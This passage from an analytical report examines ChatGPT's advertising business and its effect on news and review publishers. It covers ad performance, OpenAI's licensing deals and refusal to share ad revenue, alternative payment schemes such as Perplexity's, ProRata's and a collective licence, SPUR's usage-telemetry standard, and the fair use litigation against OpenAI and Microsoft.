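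Earlier results were weak too. Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* reported that a client of the search advertising firm Adthena had a click-through rate of 0.91% in ChatGPT in March, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search ads in the client's sector. At the launch price of $60 per thousand showings, that would be about $6.60 a click. Paying by the click has since moved the risk of getting few clicks to OpenAI, but advertisers still have to worry about what people do after they click.

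Poor returns give companies good reason to leave their search budgets with Google. They are weaker evidence about display, because Kaiser and Schulze didn't compare ChatGPT with ads on newspaper sites. An advertiser who finds display "almost unmeasurable" might prefer a channel that reports clicks and sales, even disappointing ones. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT, LLM referrals convert worse than Google Search* reports an earlier analysis of 973 online shops, which found that visitors who followed affiliate links were more likely to buy than visitors who came from ChatGPT's unpaid links. Review publishers can take some comfort from this, because it gives shops no reason to drop the review sites that still send them readers.

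The Kaiser and Schulze study also suggests that ads may reduce clicks on unpaid links. OpenAI launched its ads country by country and had not yet reached the European Union when the data ended on 22 August, so the study used the EU as a comparison group. ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops fell by an estimated 6–8% after the ads arrived. Some people may have clicked on a shop's ad instead of its free link. That wouldn't affect a magazine that buys no ads, but an ad could still draw attention away from the magazine's link. The study covers only shops, so it supports but doesn't confirm the anonymous executive's prediction about publishers.

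### Buying ChatGPT ads with the same tools

Advertisers can now move money from a publisher to ChatGPT with much less effort than at the launch in February, when a company had to deal with OpenAI directly and commit at least $250,000. OpenAI has since made deals with Magnite and PubMatic, which connect advertisers with publishers' ad space. Buyers can now set budgets, enter bids and upload ads for ChatGPT through software they already use. An OpenAI spokesperson said the aim was to fit the way advertisers already run campaigns, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns in ChatGPT.

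A newspaper that relies on Magnite to sell its ad space now shares its sales agent with OpenAI. Someone planning a car maker's campaign can move $5,000 from news sites to ChatGPT without opening a new account. They can move the money back just as easily if the ads fail, and given the returns so far, many buyers may do so.

Amazon's deal opened ChatGPT to a different group of advertisers. Many companies that advertise with Amazon want to sell a particular product, so an ad below an answer about which kettle to buy suits them well. The deal therefore seems to threaten a site that reviews kettles more than a newspaper that sells brand-awareness ads to banks.

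Some of these links could also bring money to publishers. *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* (Rijo, 2026) describes how StackAdapt, another ad-buying platform, lets companies show follow-up connected TV and display ads to people who have seen their ads in ChatGPT. If the jacket maker shows the Scottish walker another ad on a newspaper's site, the newspaper earns something from a campaign that began in ChatGPT. StackAdapt hasn't explained how it matches an ad view in ChatGPT to a person elsewhere, and OpenAI says advertisers receive only aggregate data.

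### Is Google the larger threat?

Messer told Digiday that he worried more about Google than OpenAI, because ads in AI Overviews gave Google a reason to keep people on its own pages. Google can also introduce such ads far more easily, because it already has advertisers, while OpenAI had to recruit them one by one. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that by May 2026 Google was placing ads in AI Overviews by default, using advertisers' existing Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns. Google had also begun testing personalized shopping ads in AI Mode in December 2025. In January 2026 it was still keeping ads out of its Gemini app, and Messer expected that to continue.

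EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers* forecasts that AI ad spending in the United States will reach $32 billion in 2026. Of this, 82.5%, or about $26 billion, will go to Google's ordinary paid listings on pages that also show an AI Overview. It expects the total to exceed $68 billion by 2030, with 8% going to chatbots and about a third to ads within conversational search, such as Google's AI Mode.

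Most of the $26 billion is search advertising that Google would probably have sold without any AI summary, so it doesn't represent a new loss to publishers. It does show that Google can answer a question itself and still get paid for ads on the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that sponsored ads and the summary occupy separate parts of the page, so the summary doesn't take up space that Google sells. Only 0.51% of the pages with an Overview had an ad above it, though the sample included few shopping searches.

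Publishers also have a stronger case that their work helps sell Google's ads than that it helps sell ChatGPT's. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites Google's statement that it uses the search query and the content of the AI Overview when serving ads. If a magazine's tent test leads an Overview to recommend a four-season model for Scotland, that advice can affect which ad appears. OpenAI's list of the signals used for ChatGPT ads doesn't include the web pages ChatGPT fetched for its answer.

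Messer's suspicion about Google's motives is harder to test. Google made money from results pages long before it had AI Overviews, and its ads also send people to other websites. It may show the summaries simply because users like them. To show that ads are making Google keep more readers on its own pages, someone would need evidence that it shows more or fuller summaries where ads earn it the most.

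Messer was right to worry more about Google than about ChatGPT ads, judging by the effect on publishers' income. UK news publishers get 37% of their referrals from Google, according to the CMA. If a publisher with that share lost a third of those visits, about the size of the worldwide fall in 2025, it would lose roughly 12% of its referred visits. Its display income from referred visits would fall by about as much, unless it could raise prices. By comparison, display budgets would have lost about 2% even on the extreme assumption that ChatGPT's first $1 billion came entirely from them. However, AI Overviews explain only part of the fall in visits, and the ads in them may explain very little of it.

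## What OpenAI pays publishers, and other ways to divide the money

OpenAI pays some publishers through licensing deals, so the claim that publishers get no cut is only partly true. But OpenAI has never announced that a publisher will get a percentage of its ad revenue, and it has twice told publishers that it had no plans to offer one.

### What OpenAI has said about sharing

OpenAI first declined to share ad revenue with publishers in October 2024, more than a year before ChatGPT had ads. OpenAI executive Varun Shetty told a publishers' conference in Brussels that the company didn't currently intend to share ad revenue from SearchGPT, a prototype search engine open to about 10,000 Americans, but he called the question "an evolving space". *OpenAI exec rules out sharing revenue from SearchGPT with publishers, for now* (Maher, 2024) reports that Shetty expected SearchGPT to compensate publishers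 with "significant incremental traffic from new audiences". He said any publisher could opt out, so OpenAI had to offer enough value to keep them in.

According to Arnould, Shetty said in January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the ads, that the company was not exploring two other kinds of payment, content marketplaces and fees for crawling. He suggested that ChatGPT might instead sell subscriptions for publishers, for example by offering one to someone who often reads a particular newspaper through it.

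Shetty gave the clearest answer in Marseille in June. Asked whether OpenAI was considering a revenue share for content that appears next to ads, he said "Not at this point." Tobitt doesn't report him giving a reason specific to ads. He instead described other benefits for publishers. ChatGPT would learn which sources each user prefers, which should help publishers keep their loyal readers, and publishers could use OpenAI's technology in their own work and products.

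This offer differs from the one in 2024, when traffic was supposed to compensate publishers. By June, Shetty no longer considered traffic the core value of appearing in ChatGPT search. OpenAI has therefore given up its original reason for not sharing ad revenue but kept the policy. The new benefits may be real, but nobody has quantified them, and a publisher whose readers come mostly from search has few loyal readers for ChatGPT to bring back.

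The moderator, Ezra Eeman, told Shetty that most of the publishers in the room had no deal and might never get one. Shetty replied that OpenAI had started with the countries where many people used ChatGPT and looked for at least a few trusted publishers in each. He said it now wanted partners that would build its technology into their organizations and were keen to experiment with a new audience. He admitted that this probably described many of the publishers in the room.

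His answer explains how OpenAI spent its money, but it doesn't show that the other publishers contribute nothing. ChatGPT can retrieve an unlicensed newspaper's articles if the newspaper allows OpenAI's crawler. But once OpenAI had deals with a few good publishers in a country, it had little need to pay the next one.

OpenAI has not announced a policy change since June. Its ChatGPT Business Hub now gives publishers some of the data that Shetty said in January he hoped to provide. OpenAI has also signed more licensing deals but has not announced a share of ad revenue in any of them.

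### What a licensing deal contains

OpenAI's best-known agreement with a publisher is its 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London and *The Australian*. The deal lets OpenAI display News Corp's journalism in response to users' questions and use it to improve OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). It covers current and archived articles from News Corp's news titles, but nothing from its other businesses.

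The Guardian's February 2025 deal included display rights, under which OpenAI (2025) promised ChatGPT users extended summaries of the Guardian's reporting, with attribution and links. The Guardian would also introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, across its business.

Early deals were largely about training. Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast on media and AI, has logged 99 licensing deals between content owners and AI companies. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he says that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training, while today training is the main emphasis in 40–50%. Retrieval is catching up with training, which suits publishers who want to be paid for the use of their work beside ads, because a payment for retrieval can rise each time ChatGPT uses an article.

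AI companies pay publishers a lump sum, a fee for each use or a mix of both, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain*. Le Monde's deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta guarantee it a minimum payment even if the three companies hardly use its articles. A fee for each use still doesn't give publishers a share of ad revenue. If OpenAI paid a newspaper for each article displayed, the newspaper would earn the same from an answer with an ad that made OpenAI $5 from a click as from an answer with no ad.

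OpenAI may pay publishers partly in credits for its technology, as it reportedly does with News Corp. Those credits are worth their full value only to a publisher that would have bought the technology anyway. Publishers have also valued the promise of links. One executive told Digiday in 2025 that their company had signed with OpenAI mainly for "meaningful attribution", which they expected to be worth more than the fee in the long run. That now looks like a bad forecast, because few people click on links in ChatGPT.

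OpenAI's deal with Yelp, a site where people review local businesses, comes closer to giving the publisher a share of what users spend. It includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can become a customer lead for Yelp without leaving the answer. Under a similar deal, a magazine that tests rain jackets would earn a commission when a reader bought one through ChatGPT. The commission would replace the income that review sites stand to lose, while a payment for displaying the review might not.

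### What the deals are worth

News Corp's agreement is reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Most deals are far smaller, and Digiday's *The pros and cons of different AI revenue models for publishers* put the usual reported range at $1 million to $5 million a year in 2025. Kelly points out that almost all of this money is profit, because the publisher has already paid for the articles. He thinks News Corp's $50 million a year could be more than most of its publications earn in profit.

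The drawback of a fixed fee is that it stays the same when ad sales grow. News Corp's $50 million equaled 5% of ChatGPT's ad revenue at the August pace of $1 billion a year. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the annualized run rate had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). At that pace, the fee equals 1.7% of ad revenue. The holiday shopping season probably inflates the newer figure, which was up from $2 billion. But News Corp would have received its fee even if OpenAI had never sold an ad.

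Publishers outside the largest groups expect much less. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian lifestyle site Man of Many, told AdNews in *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that a mid-size independent publisher might get "low hundreds of thousands a year at best", if an AI company called at all. He also calculated what his archive would be worth at the price of scraped text. The data company Bright Data sells news articles from $250 per 100,000, so the more than 10,000 articles that Man of Many has published over 13 years would be worth about $25.

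Purcell's $25 covers copies of articles but not the publisher's permission. It also applies to old articles, which AI companies have probably collected already. He thinks these companies will still pay for today's reporting and for product tests that exist nowhere else. But his calculation shows why a publisher has trouble asking for much. OpenAI will compare the fee with the cheapest other way to get similar information, regardless of what the article cost to produce.

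Some large publishers have begun to report income from licensing. USA Today Co. reported "notable" revenue from AI licences in the first quarter of 2026, but warned investors that the money would be "lumpy or unpredictable". At People Inc., which publishes *People* magazine, revenue from licensing and similar sources grew 26% to $40.7 million, while revenue from ads that depend on visits fell 1% to $150.5 million. These licensing totals also include income from sources such as Apple News, and both companies' growth came largely from deals with Meta.

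### Did publishers get a share when they renewed?

In January, Digiday expected publishers with licensing deals to seek a share of the ad revenue when the deals came up for renewal. Future, a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites, first signed with OpenAI in 2024 and provided a test of that expectation on 3 December.

Future, which owns TechRadar and Tom's Guide, has about as good a claim to ChatGPT's ad money as any publisher. ChatGPT often displayed both sites as sources in the shopping study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

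The terms the companies have announced cover content and software. Future (2026) says its portfolio will continue to bring specialist news and lifestyle content to ChatGPT. Kerr (2026), in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, adds that Future will give ChatGPT Enterprise to its whole organization. Nothing in these terms suggests that Future will receive a percentage of ad revenue.

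Future wasn't in a strong position to hold out. Kerr reports that it was cutting jobs and had just posted an annual loss of £202.2 million. A company in that state may well prefer a guaranteed fee, even a modest one, to a percentage of a business less than a year old. The renewal doesn't refute Digiday's prediction, because Digiday expected only that publishers would ask, and such negotiations are private.

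Two French groups signed new deals in November. On the 16th, the media division of the luxury group LVMH agreed to make its journalism available in ChatGPT. ChatGPT will show summaries and excerpts from 17 titles, including *Les Echos*, *Le Parisien* and *Paris Match*, with links to the articles. The division will also give its teams OpenAI's tools. The official announcement disclosed neither the price nor any revenue-sharing terms, according to *OpenAI与LVMH媒体部门签约* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

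Le Figaro followed two days later. Its partnership covers current and archived articles, which again appear as summaries and excerpts with links. The newspaper also plans to introduce ChatGPT Enterprise in various teams. OpenAI's announcement gives no financial terms.

The public knows what ChatGPT may show from these publishers, but not what OpenAI pays them. A confidential clause could include a share of ad revenue. That seems unlikely after Shetty's answer in June, and a publisher that had won such a clause would have good reason to publicize it. The secrecy also helps OpenAI in later negotiations. Publishing executives told Digiday that they often can't tell whether they are getting good terms, because they don't know what other publishers got.

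### Perplexity's share and ProRata's half

Perplexity, a much smaller AI search company, introduced an ad revenue share in July 2024. When it showed an ad with an answer that cited a participating publisher, the publisher could receive up to 25% of what the ad earned. Time, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times* joined. Perplexity appealed to publishers partly because it replied to those that OpenAI ignored. But several executives told Digiday that they saw little money in the deal, because Perplexity had few users and few ads.

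The arrangement lost its purpose when Perplexity stopped selling ads, which it began phasing out at the end of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). An executive said that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience* reports from a *Financial Times* story. Another didn't rule out bringing them back. Perplexity stopped because it worried about losing users' trust, not because paying publishers had proved too expensive. Still, a publisher that relies on a percentage of ad revenue needs the AI company to keep selling ads.

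By then Perplexity had set up a second programme, funded by subscriptions. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) describes it as a share of the revenue from a new product, Comet Plus. Digiday reports that the pool also includes revenue from Perplexity's more expensive subscriptions, which would make it much larger. Perplexity keeps 20% and divides the rest among publishers according to visits to their sites by people, crawlers and AI agents acting for a user. If only the $5 monthly fee for Comet Plus counts, each subscriber brings publishers $4 a month.

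ProRata, a start-up with an AI search engine called Gist, promises publishers more. Its founder, Bill Gross, says it gives them half of its overall revenue, including money from ads and subscriptions. Software analyses each answer to estimate which publishers' content it came from, and ProRata divides the publishers' half accordingly. One executive described a limit of 5% of that half for each citation. A site cited seven times would get 35% of that half, or 17.5% of the total revenue.

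More than 400 publishers had signed up by spring 2025, and Gross expected to send the first cheques in the second quarter of that year. In September 2026, Kelly said that as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had still not been paid. Half of Gist's revenue is a generous share, but it is worth nothing until Gist earns some. OpenAI, by contrast, has rapidly growing ad sales but gives publishers no share of them.

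### A single licence for many publishers

Negotiating with each publisher separately takes months, which is one reason small publishers don't get deals. Songwriters solved a similar problem long ago. A radio station in the United States can buy the right to play a whole catalogue from a body such as ASCAP, which pays the composers, instead of negotiating with each one.

The Internet Licensing Collective wants to do the same for web pages. It began in 2025 as Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, which, according to the Reuters Institute, offered a standard way for websites to publish licence terms that software can read and an organization to negotiate and collect payments for its members. Its supporters include People Inc., Vox Media, BuzzFeed and USA Today Co. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* reports that the partnerships are not exclusive, so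 a member can still sign its own deal with OpenAI. The collective is a non-profit that charges no dues and takes a percentage of the money it passes on, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026).

In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the collective. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use everything in the collective in its AI search engine, Scout. The collective pays publishers according to how Yahoo uses their content. The fee is a percentage of the licensee's revenue, and the percentage rises as that revenue grows. With made-up rates, a start-up with $1 million in revenue might pay 5%, or $50,000, while a company with $1 billion might pay 20%, or $200 million. This keeps the licence affordable for new companies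 and gives publishers a larger share of a successful company's revenue.

Yahoo hasn't disclosed what it pays. It is also an unusual first customer, because it had backed the collective since its launch. Its signing shows that the licence can work for a company that already likes the idea, but publishers can't infer much from it about whether OpenAI would sign.

On the day of the Yahoo announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. That share of ChatGPT's ad revenue alone, at the $3 billion pace, would be $450 million to $1.05 billion a year. But Mather based its estimate partly on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they train on more text. These laws are little help in estimating the value of a phone review that ChatGPT retrieves to answer a user's question.

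### Why publishers want usage records

Any payment based on use requires someone to count the uses. AI companies now do the counting, and publishers see very little of it. A newspaper's server records that ChatGPT fetched an article, but not whether the article influenced an answer, whether ChatGPT cited it or how many people saw it. If ChatGPT answers later questions from a stored copy, the server doesn't record those uses.

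The journalist Ulrike Langer gives the example of a model that fetches an article once and uses it a thousand times months later. That may be exaggerated for ChatGPT, which kept copies for only about half an hour in TollBit's tests. But on the morning after an election, thousands of people could read answers based on one article in that half hour.

A group of British publishers, including the BBC, the Guardian and the *Financial Times*, founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026 to close this gap. The Associated Press joined in July. Tobitt's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026) reports that more than 40 new members joined in October, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist.

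SPUR published a draft of its Content Telemetry Standard in June. Telemetry here means records that an AI company's systems send to the publisher automatically. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* lists five events that would produce a record:

- Retrieved: the AI system obtains the article, whether from the publisher's site or from a stored copy.
- Grounded: the system uses the article as evidence for an answer.
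- Cited: the answer credits the article or links to it.
- Displayed: part of the article appears in the answer.
- Engaged: the user does something with the result, such as clicking on the link.

Suppose ChatGPT fetches camera tests from ten magazines, bases its answer on four of them, cites three and sends one visitor to one magazine. Payment for retrieval would go to ten magazines, payment for grounding to four, and payment for clicks to one. Publishers can't negotiate sensibly over which contract to choose until they know how often each event happens. David Buttle, the main architect of the standard, worked on the *Financial Times*' deal with OpenAI and says that early deals like it weren't built around usage data. Under the draft, AI companies would report each event as it happens, according to Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content*.

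The draft has a large weakness, which Buttle doesn't dispute. A publisher can use its own server to check some retrievals, but only the AI company, which has to pay for the other four events, can observe them. A cryptographic signature would prove who sent a record, but not that the record was accurate or that the company had reported every event. Buttle proposes writing audit rights into contracts and having outside firms do the checking, as they do for online ads. TollBit and two other licensing companies have said they will adopt the standard, but by late July no leading AI lab had promised to send the records.

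Sharing ad revenue would also require a record of whether an ad appeared below an answer and how much it earned. None of SPUR's five events includes this information. OpenAI's Business Hub offers data on visibility and clicks, which partly overlaps with SPUR's list, but even a publisher with complete telemetry would have to rely on OpenAI's figure for the revenue to be shared.

Some publishers doubt that they need a coalition. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, which has a guaranteed minimum payment from OpenAI, asked in June why he should join one to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". Buttle replied that OpenAI had paid Le Monde to reduce a legal risk and would use its articles with or without a deal. He added that publishers could join a coalition and also have a deal with OpenAI, as the Guardian and the *Financial Times* do. Dreyfus has the better argument in the short run,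 because his newspaper is being paid now. But when the minimum comes up for renewal, Le Monde will get a better price if it knows how much ChatGPT has used its work.

### What half of the ad money would pay

Suppose that ads earn OpenAI $17 per thousand answers to shopping questions, which is roughly what it would earn by placing an ad below 28% of the answers at the launch price of $60 per thousand showings. Suppose also that OpenAI shares half of this money with publishers, and that each answer cites four of them.

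Each answer then earns 1.7 cents on average. The publishers' half is 0.85 cents, so each of the four gets about 0.21 cents. In an earlier example, a visit to an article with three display ads earned the publisher three cents. A publisher therefore needs about 14 citations to make up for one lost visit.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

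| Change | Payment per citation | Citations needed to replace one visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 cents | 14 |
| Publishers get 25% instead of 50% | 0.11 cents | 28 |
| Each answer cites two publishers | 0.43 cents | 7 |
| A visit is worth 10 cents | 0.21 cents | 47 |
| Ads earn $6 per thousand answers | 0.08 cents | 40 |
| Ads earn $1.80 per thousand answers | 0.02 cents | 133 |

The 10-cent visit could be to a review site that earns commissions as well as ad revenue. Ads would earn about $6 per thousand answers if advertisers paid $3 a click and 0.68% of people clicked, the rate Similarweb found. In the last row, the price is still $60, but an ad appears below only 3% of answers, close to the upper limit from the August academic audit.

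Most citations don't take a visit away from the publisher. A publisher that gets one visit for every 14 citations gains visits overall if fewer than one in 14 of the people who read those answers, or about 7%, would otherwise have opened its page.

In the household study by Shi and colleagues, 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside website. If every ChatGPT answer replaced a Google query, and the lost visits would have been split equally among the answer's four sources, each source would lose roughly 7.8 visits per hundred answers. It would lose about 23 cents in display ads and receive about 21 cents from OpenAI. So on questions that attract many ads, a 50% share might nearly replace the display income that publishers lose, but it would fall well short for a site that earns 10 cents a visit.

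The study covered all kinds of queries, and many of the visits went to shops or reference sites, so publishers may lose less than this. The 50% is the share ProRata promised, not an estimate of what publishers add. In the earlier Shapley value example, the two publishers together received 40% of the revenue, or about 17% if OpenAI counted as a contributor.

### Who gains under each formula

All the figures so far are for questions that attract ads. Suppose ChatGPT also answers a thousand questions about a war, citing a newspaper and three other publishers each time, and OpenAI shows no ads with those answers. The thousand shopping answers still each cite a review site and three other publishers, and still bring in $17 in total. For simplicity, suppose also that ChatGPT fetches each cited page once per answer.

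| Formula | Review site gets | Newspaper gets |
|---|---|---|
| Half the ad revenue from each answer, divided among its sources (similar to Perplexity's old programme) | $2.13 | $0 |
| Half of all revenue, pooled and divided by citations (similar to ProRata) | $1.06 | $1.06 |
| 0.1 cents for each page fetched (similar to TollBit) | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The first formula matches the publishers' complaint most closely, because it pays them for the ads that appear beside their own work. But it would give newspapers nothing for their most expensive reporting. A pool pays the newspaper from money that the review site helped to earn, much as a newspaper's travel section helps to pay for its war reporting. A review site with a different owner would have good reason to object, unless news attracts people to ChatGPT who later ask about phones, and there is little evidence that it does. The collective's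 licence also ties the total to the licensee's revenue and pays publishers by use, so its results would probably be closer to the pool's than to the first formula's.

A fee per page fetched doesn't depend on ads. TollBit lets publishers set the price an AI system must pay to get a page. This would also pay publishers for pages that ChatGPT reads but never cites. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that OpenAI's search returned about 37 pages per shopping question. At 0.1 cents each, those pages would cost 3.7 cents, more than twice the 1.7 cents that the ads bring in. OpenAI would have to fetch fewer pages or refuse the price. A flat fee also gives people a reason to fill the market with cheap, worthless pages, which one executive told Digiday was the main worry about TollBit.

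A publisher that already has a licensing deal could earn less by switching to a share of ad revenue. At 0.21 cents per citation, a publisher would need about 470 million citations a year to earn $1 million, the low end of the usual range. News Corp would need about 23.5 billion to match its $50 million. With ChatGPT ads at the $3 billion pace, that is about one in every 30 citations that could appear beside ads, and much of News Corp's journalism is about subjects where OpenAI shows no ads. Large news groups are therefore likely to do better with a fixed fee, at least until ad sales are many times larger. A guaranteed minimum plus a share of ad revenue would protect them whether or not ad sales grow, so publishers should probably ask for that at renewal.

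Small publishers get nothing now, so any share would be a gain. A formula that pays every publisher by use would also get them money without a negotiation, which OpenAI won't start. But a specialist site with a million citations a year would earn only about $2,100, which might pay for one or two product tests.

One likely reason OpenAI prefers the present arrangement is that sharing ad revenue could cost it much more. It has around 20 licensing deals with publishers, according to Tobitt. If News Corp's costs $50 million a year and the others cost $1 million to $5 million each, OpenAI pays roughly $70 million to $145 million a year in total. Half of a $3 billion ad business would be $1.5 billion, although OpenAI would owe less because some answers with ads cite no publisher. Even a 5% share would cost about as much as all the deals together, and the payments would grow as OpenAI sold more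 ads.

OpenAI can keep the cheaper arrangement as long as publishers have no way to force a change. Some have used lawsuits to get a better offer. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Buttle thinks a precedent-setting American ruling against unlicensed retrieval would be "likely to force a licensing market into existence", because a licence would then cost AI companies less than operating without one.

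## Could the courts make OpenAI pay?

Whether publishers can make OpenAI pay for copying their articles depends mostly on fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission or payment. If the law allows the copying, publishers can charge only for what OpenAI still needs from them, such as access to a paywalled site. If it doesn't, they can sue for damages, ask a judge to stop the copying or sell OpenAI a licence.

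### Where ads could matter

Judges weigh four factors, which the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) sets out:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original.
- The nature of the original. Factual writing gets less protection than fiction.
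- How much of the original the copier used.
- The effect on the potential market for the original, or on its value.

Ads make ChatGPT more commercial, but OpenAI was already selling subscriptions, and a profit motive rarely decides a fair use case. The Department of Justice points out that news reporting, which Congress listed as a likely fair use, is generally a business too. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose brief supports neither side, calls the commercial nature of highly transformative uses "essentially irrelevant" (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). Ads would matter more if a judge had already found that ChatGPT's answers serve the same purpose as the publishers' articles. OpenAI would then be selling advertisers the attention of people who want the news, as newspapers do.

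The Supreme Court has also said that courts should be less lenient when a copyrighted work is used to advertise a product. That would apply if a jacket maker copied a magazine's review into its ad, but it is a poor fit for an ad that merely appears below a ChatGPT answer.

Publishers face a harder problem in proving market harm, because copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts. In a 2015 case about Google Books, the federal appeals court for New York ruled that lost sales generally don't count as harm when people don't buy a book because they found the fact they needed in a short extract. By the same reasoning, a newspaper can't claim harm merely because a reader learned an election result from ChatGPT. Its claim is weaker still if a bank moves an ad budget to ChatGPT, since a rival that had copied nothing could have won the same budget.

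Lost licensing fees are a more promising harm for publishers to claim. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a robust market for AI licences exists and that damage to it counts as harm. Sag replies that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses, and that a licence bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit doesn't establish a broader market. OpenAI's deals could be evidence for either side, because OpenAI is paying for content but may also be reducing its legal risk.

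ChatGPT's ads have played little part in the public arguments so far. The unredacted passages on fair use in OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) don't mention them, and neither does the government's statement or PPC Land's detailed account of the publishers' main brief. In the Daily News' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the newspapers use the phrase "siphoning of advertising revenue" to describe what the internet did to local news in earlier years. Redactions cover revenue comparisons and executives' comments, so the sealed versions may say more about the ads.

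The Times sued in December 2023, and the articles it lists run from 1928 to 2024. ChatGPT didn't show its first ad until February 2026, which helps to explain the silence about ads.

### The case before Judge Stein

Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, is handling the Times' suit together with about a dozen similar cases. The other news plaintiffs are the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*. Ziff Davis owns CNET and PCMag, whose reviews are closer to ChatGPT's ad business than most of the articles in the case. Together the plaintiffs list more than 10.8 million works.

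On 4 September 2026, the news plaintiffs and the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts aren't in dispute. PPC Land reports that the publishers want both companies held liable for copying at several stages, from collecting articles to training models and writing answers.

The Times and the Daily News group compare texts to show that particular articles were in the training data. They ask for judgment only on articles that pass two tests. The defendants' copy has to contain at least 80% of the article's runs of three words, and one passage of 16 words has to be identical in both. Articles that don't meet both conditions would go to a jury.

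The publishers' main argument is substitution. According to Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, the plaintiffs rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. The court found that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. The publishers say that chatbots and newspapers likewise both serve to deliver news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that they make this argument about both training and retrieval. They add that the defendants copied whole articles even though the defendants' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalize without them.

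The publishers also argue that cheap machine-written news will flood their market. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. A California judge, Vince Chhabria, suggested in 2025 that this kind of harm, called market dilution, could defeat a fair use defence. The Department of Justice rejects the theory, arguing that articles that copy no protected wording compete lawfully, however many there are.

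### The paywall evidence

Readers have to pay to see a paywalled article, so copying one without paying looks more like avoiding a price than reading the open web. Davies and Guaglione reported on the unsealed court records under a headline in which a paywall violation "eviscerates" the fair use defence. How damaging the evidence is depends on who got past the paywall and how.

OpenAI could have received paywalled articles without breaking through a paywall itself, through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that it used for training. Some paywalls send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's scraper never runs that code, so it can save the full text.

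The publishers also point to a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI obtained under a licence for non-commercial language research and education. They list custom versions of ChatGPT, built by outsiders on OpenAI's platform, with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. The names suggest that the outsiders wanted these tools to get around paywalls, but they don't prove that OpenAI's own crawlers did so.

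OpenAI says it filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, did not bypass paywalls and did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the licensed Times collection, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

A company can end up paying for how it obtained its copies even if training on them is lawful. In a 2025 case that authors brought against Anthropic, a California judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Lawyers disagree about how much the source of the copies should matter. The Copyright Alliance wants courts to weigh knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use, while Sag would have them consider the source only as part of market harm.

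### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that nobody owns facts and that its models express them in their own words. Its expert found 24 verbatim copies in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages had 29 and 43 words. In a separate test, OpenAI's expert asked about 710 of the articles and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs.

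The publishers' experts tried harder to extract copied text, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that aren't public. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they tested, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. Google won the Google Books case even though the plaintiffs' experts had extracted 16% of a book.

These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites articles from memory, but they don't show whether copying the articles for training was lawful, or whether it is lawful to fetch an article and reword it.

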